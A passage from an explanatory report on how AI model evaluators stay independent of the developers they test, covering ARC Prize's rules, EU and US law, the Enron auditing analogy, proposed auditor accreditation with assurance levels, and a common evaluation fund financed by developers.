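| Publication | Epoch AI may publish results for any model | Within 30 days; sponsors can't delay results |

The ARC Prize Foundation's testing policy requires board members and staff to disclose any personal interest in a developer whose models the foundation tests, including shares, advisory roles, and past or pending jobs. Anyone with such an interest takes no part in decisions about testing that developer or publishing its results. The rule on pending jobs is useful because evaluators and developers recruit the same people, and an evaluator who hopes to join a company has a reason to please it.

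A panel of three academics, Todd Gureckis, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra, reviews the scoring method, data security and publication rules. It doesn't check each result, so it could notice a badly designed rule but would probably miss an individual score that was miscalculated or withheld.

ARC Prize publishes its results within 30 days of finishing the test if the model is already on sale, or within 30 days of release if it isn't. This stops a developer from delaying a bad score while its new model attracts customers. But the 30 days never begin if the model is never released, so a developer could learn a score privately and abandon the model without the public hearing of either. ARC Prize limits the harm by prohibiting repeated testing during development.

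ARC Prize also has wide discretion over what it tests. It spends at most $10,000 on a run, and it can change its selection criteria after consulting its board and the panel. If it finds that a company has targeted its secret tasks, it can withdraw the score, say so publicly and exclude the company from future tests. These powers matter because developers want the scores. ARC Prize could decline to test Claude Fable 5 in June without losing a client's fee, whereas an evaluator that depends on contracts would have lost income by declining.

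### What the law gives an evaluator

All these rules depend on what evaluators and developers agree to. Laws could give evaluators rights that a developer can't remove through negotiation, but so far they cover access much more than secrecy.

#### The European Union

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, evaluate a model when information from the developer isn't enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act, or when the office is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

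Under Article 92, the Commission rather than the developer appoints these experts. But the article doesn't help evaluators the Commission hasn't appointed, and it gives nobody a right to keep the test secret from the developer. The Commission has to state the purpose of its request and its reasons, so the developer learns roughly what the experts are looking for. If the experts then test the model through the API, the developer also receives their test items.

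The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, goes further on secrecy. Its safety chapter requires independent outside evaluations of models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. After release, the developer must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer promises not to train on the inputs or outputs of their tests without their express permission, and not to retaliate against them for publishing their findings, provided they follow certain rules.

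The developer's promise not to train on the tests directly addresses contamination, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to keep it, as with zero data retention. The developer also selects the evaluators, although it has to publish its criteria.

NPR reports that the AI Act recommends outside evaluation without requiring it, while Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that the Code sets out when developers must have it. These accounts are consistent because the requirement applies only to developers who sign the Code, and signing is voluntary.

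#### The United States

In the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA pledged, among other things, to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. A company can keep this pledge and still choose the evaluator, pay it and negotiate what it may see. The Accord should create more work for evaluators, but it doesn't strengthen their position against the companies that hire them or give them a right to keep their tests secret.

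NPR reported around the time of the signing that no law required third-party evaluations. Illinois's SB 315 reportedly requires audits starting in 2028, so NPR's statement is consistent with it only if NPR meant requirements already in force. An audit requirement could strengthen evaluators as a group, since developers would need to hire one. It wouldn't necessarily help any individual evaluator if developers could choose the least demanding one.

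Two California bills from 2025 concerned AI auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits, which could have given them a reason to seek certification. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. The register could have helped the public identify dishonest auditors. Neither bill, as introduced, would have entitled an evaluator to keep its test items secret from the developer.

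### When the audited company pays

Financial auditing has dealt with a similar conflict for much longer. Companies usually pay the firms that audit their accounts, although investors and lenders rely on the result. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron in the early 2000s while earning millions of dollars from it in consulting fees. When signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Enron's collapse destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions.

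Koivula and Tlaie say that research on financial auditing has found a systematic bias in management's favour, and they describe several ways it could arise in AI evaluation. An evaluator may depend on regular contracts from a single developer. Its staff may own shares in a developer where they used to work and be unable to sell them for some time, or they may hope for a job there.

An evaluator that depends on its client can also easily help it pass. A financial auditor doesn't announce which invoices it will check, because the company could then fix only those. An AI evaluator could give a developer a similar advantage by describing its test items too precisely, agreeing to test on a date that suits the developer, or letting the developer retry until it passes. None of these requires a false score, so an outsider who checked the calculations would find nothing wrong.

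After Enron, the United States continued to let companies pay their auditors but supervised the auditors more closely. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the consulting services that a firm could sell to companies it audited. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can punish them.

### Accreditation and levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This non-profit body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They also propose certificates at several levels, with endorsements for specific subjects, so that an expert in biological risk would not automatically qualify to assess computer security.

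Under the proposal, auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and work under standard contract terms, so that a developer couldn't shop around for an easy auditor. People moving between developers and auditors, in either direction, would face a waiting period. Auditors could choose their own measures instead of only confirming the developer's, and they would protect their criteria against gaming. Protecting the criteria offers some support for secret tests, but the proposal doesn't specify which parts of a test an auditor could hide.

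Accreditation could give the public a reason to trust a secret test, but inspectors would have to check the evaluator's contracts as well as the quality of the questions. They could have found FrontierMath's conflict of interest only by reading the contract with OpenAI.

The proposal also grades audits by how much confidence they justify, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What it involves | State in January 2026 |
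|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Recommended as a starting point for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More access to unpublished information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of the whole company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted and a wider range of systems and processes examined | Not yet feasible |
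| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Such a scale could reveal the weakness of a secret test to people who read only the test's score. An evaluator that relied on zero data retention could hardly claim AAL-4, however good its questions were, because it would have to take the developer's word that the questions were not kept.

People from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Epoch AI, which all do this kind of work or something close to it, helped write the proposal. They know the practical difficulties, but their organisations could also gain from rules that require more audits. Accreditation could favour established evaluators if no one else could afford to qualify. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and they ask developers, charities, investors and insurers to pay for independent studies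 of how good the audits are.

### A common fund

The accreditation plan would still let developers pay their auditors, though Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives. Koivula and Tlaie propose an alternative in which developers would pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the evaluators.

Each developer would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spends $19 billion would pay $9.5 million, and one that spends $100 billion would pay $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie say these sums are comparable to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. The fund would grow as developers spent more, and charities could add to it.

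An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum standards for evaluators, move them to another developer after a fixed period, and give them a protected way to report interference. The Frontier Model Forum could bring the first members together and provide some of the money.

A developer couldn't punish a critical evaluator by ending its contract, because the contract would be with the fund. Rotating evaluators would limit the loyalty that builds up over years of working with one company. New evaluators would also bring new tests, which would make it harder for a developer to prepare, though each evaluator would need time to learn the developer's systems.

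The fund could also solve the ownership problem, although the proposal doesn't discuss this. OpenAI owned the FrontierMath problems because it had commissioned them. If a common fund commissioned a test, the fund or the evaluator could own it, and the contract could deny every contributor access to the items. No developer could then practise on the test privately, so all would take it on equal terms.

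If a few large developers provided most of the money for a voluntary fund, they could threaten to leave together, or press for a board that chose undemanding evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum's part in starting the fund adds to this risk because its members are developers. A compulsory levy would be safer, but it would require a law.

The fund would not give evaluators access either. A developer could pay its contribution every year and still refuse to provide an unreleased model, a zero data retention agreement or an enclave. Koivula and Tlaie therefore also want clear liability for harm caused by AI, and lower insurance premiums for developers that accept credible outside assessments. Insurers may find such discounts hard to price, because a failure of a widely used model could harm many customers at once. Brundage and colleagues also propose audit requirements for government purchasing,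 with especially strict ones for systems used in health care and defence. A developer could still turn an evaluator away, but it might lose a government contract as a result.
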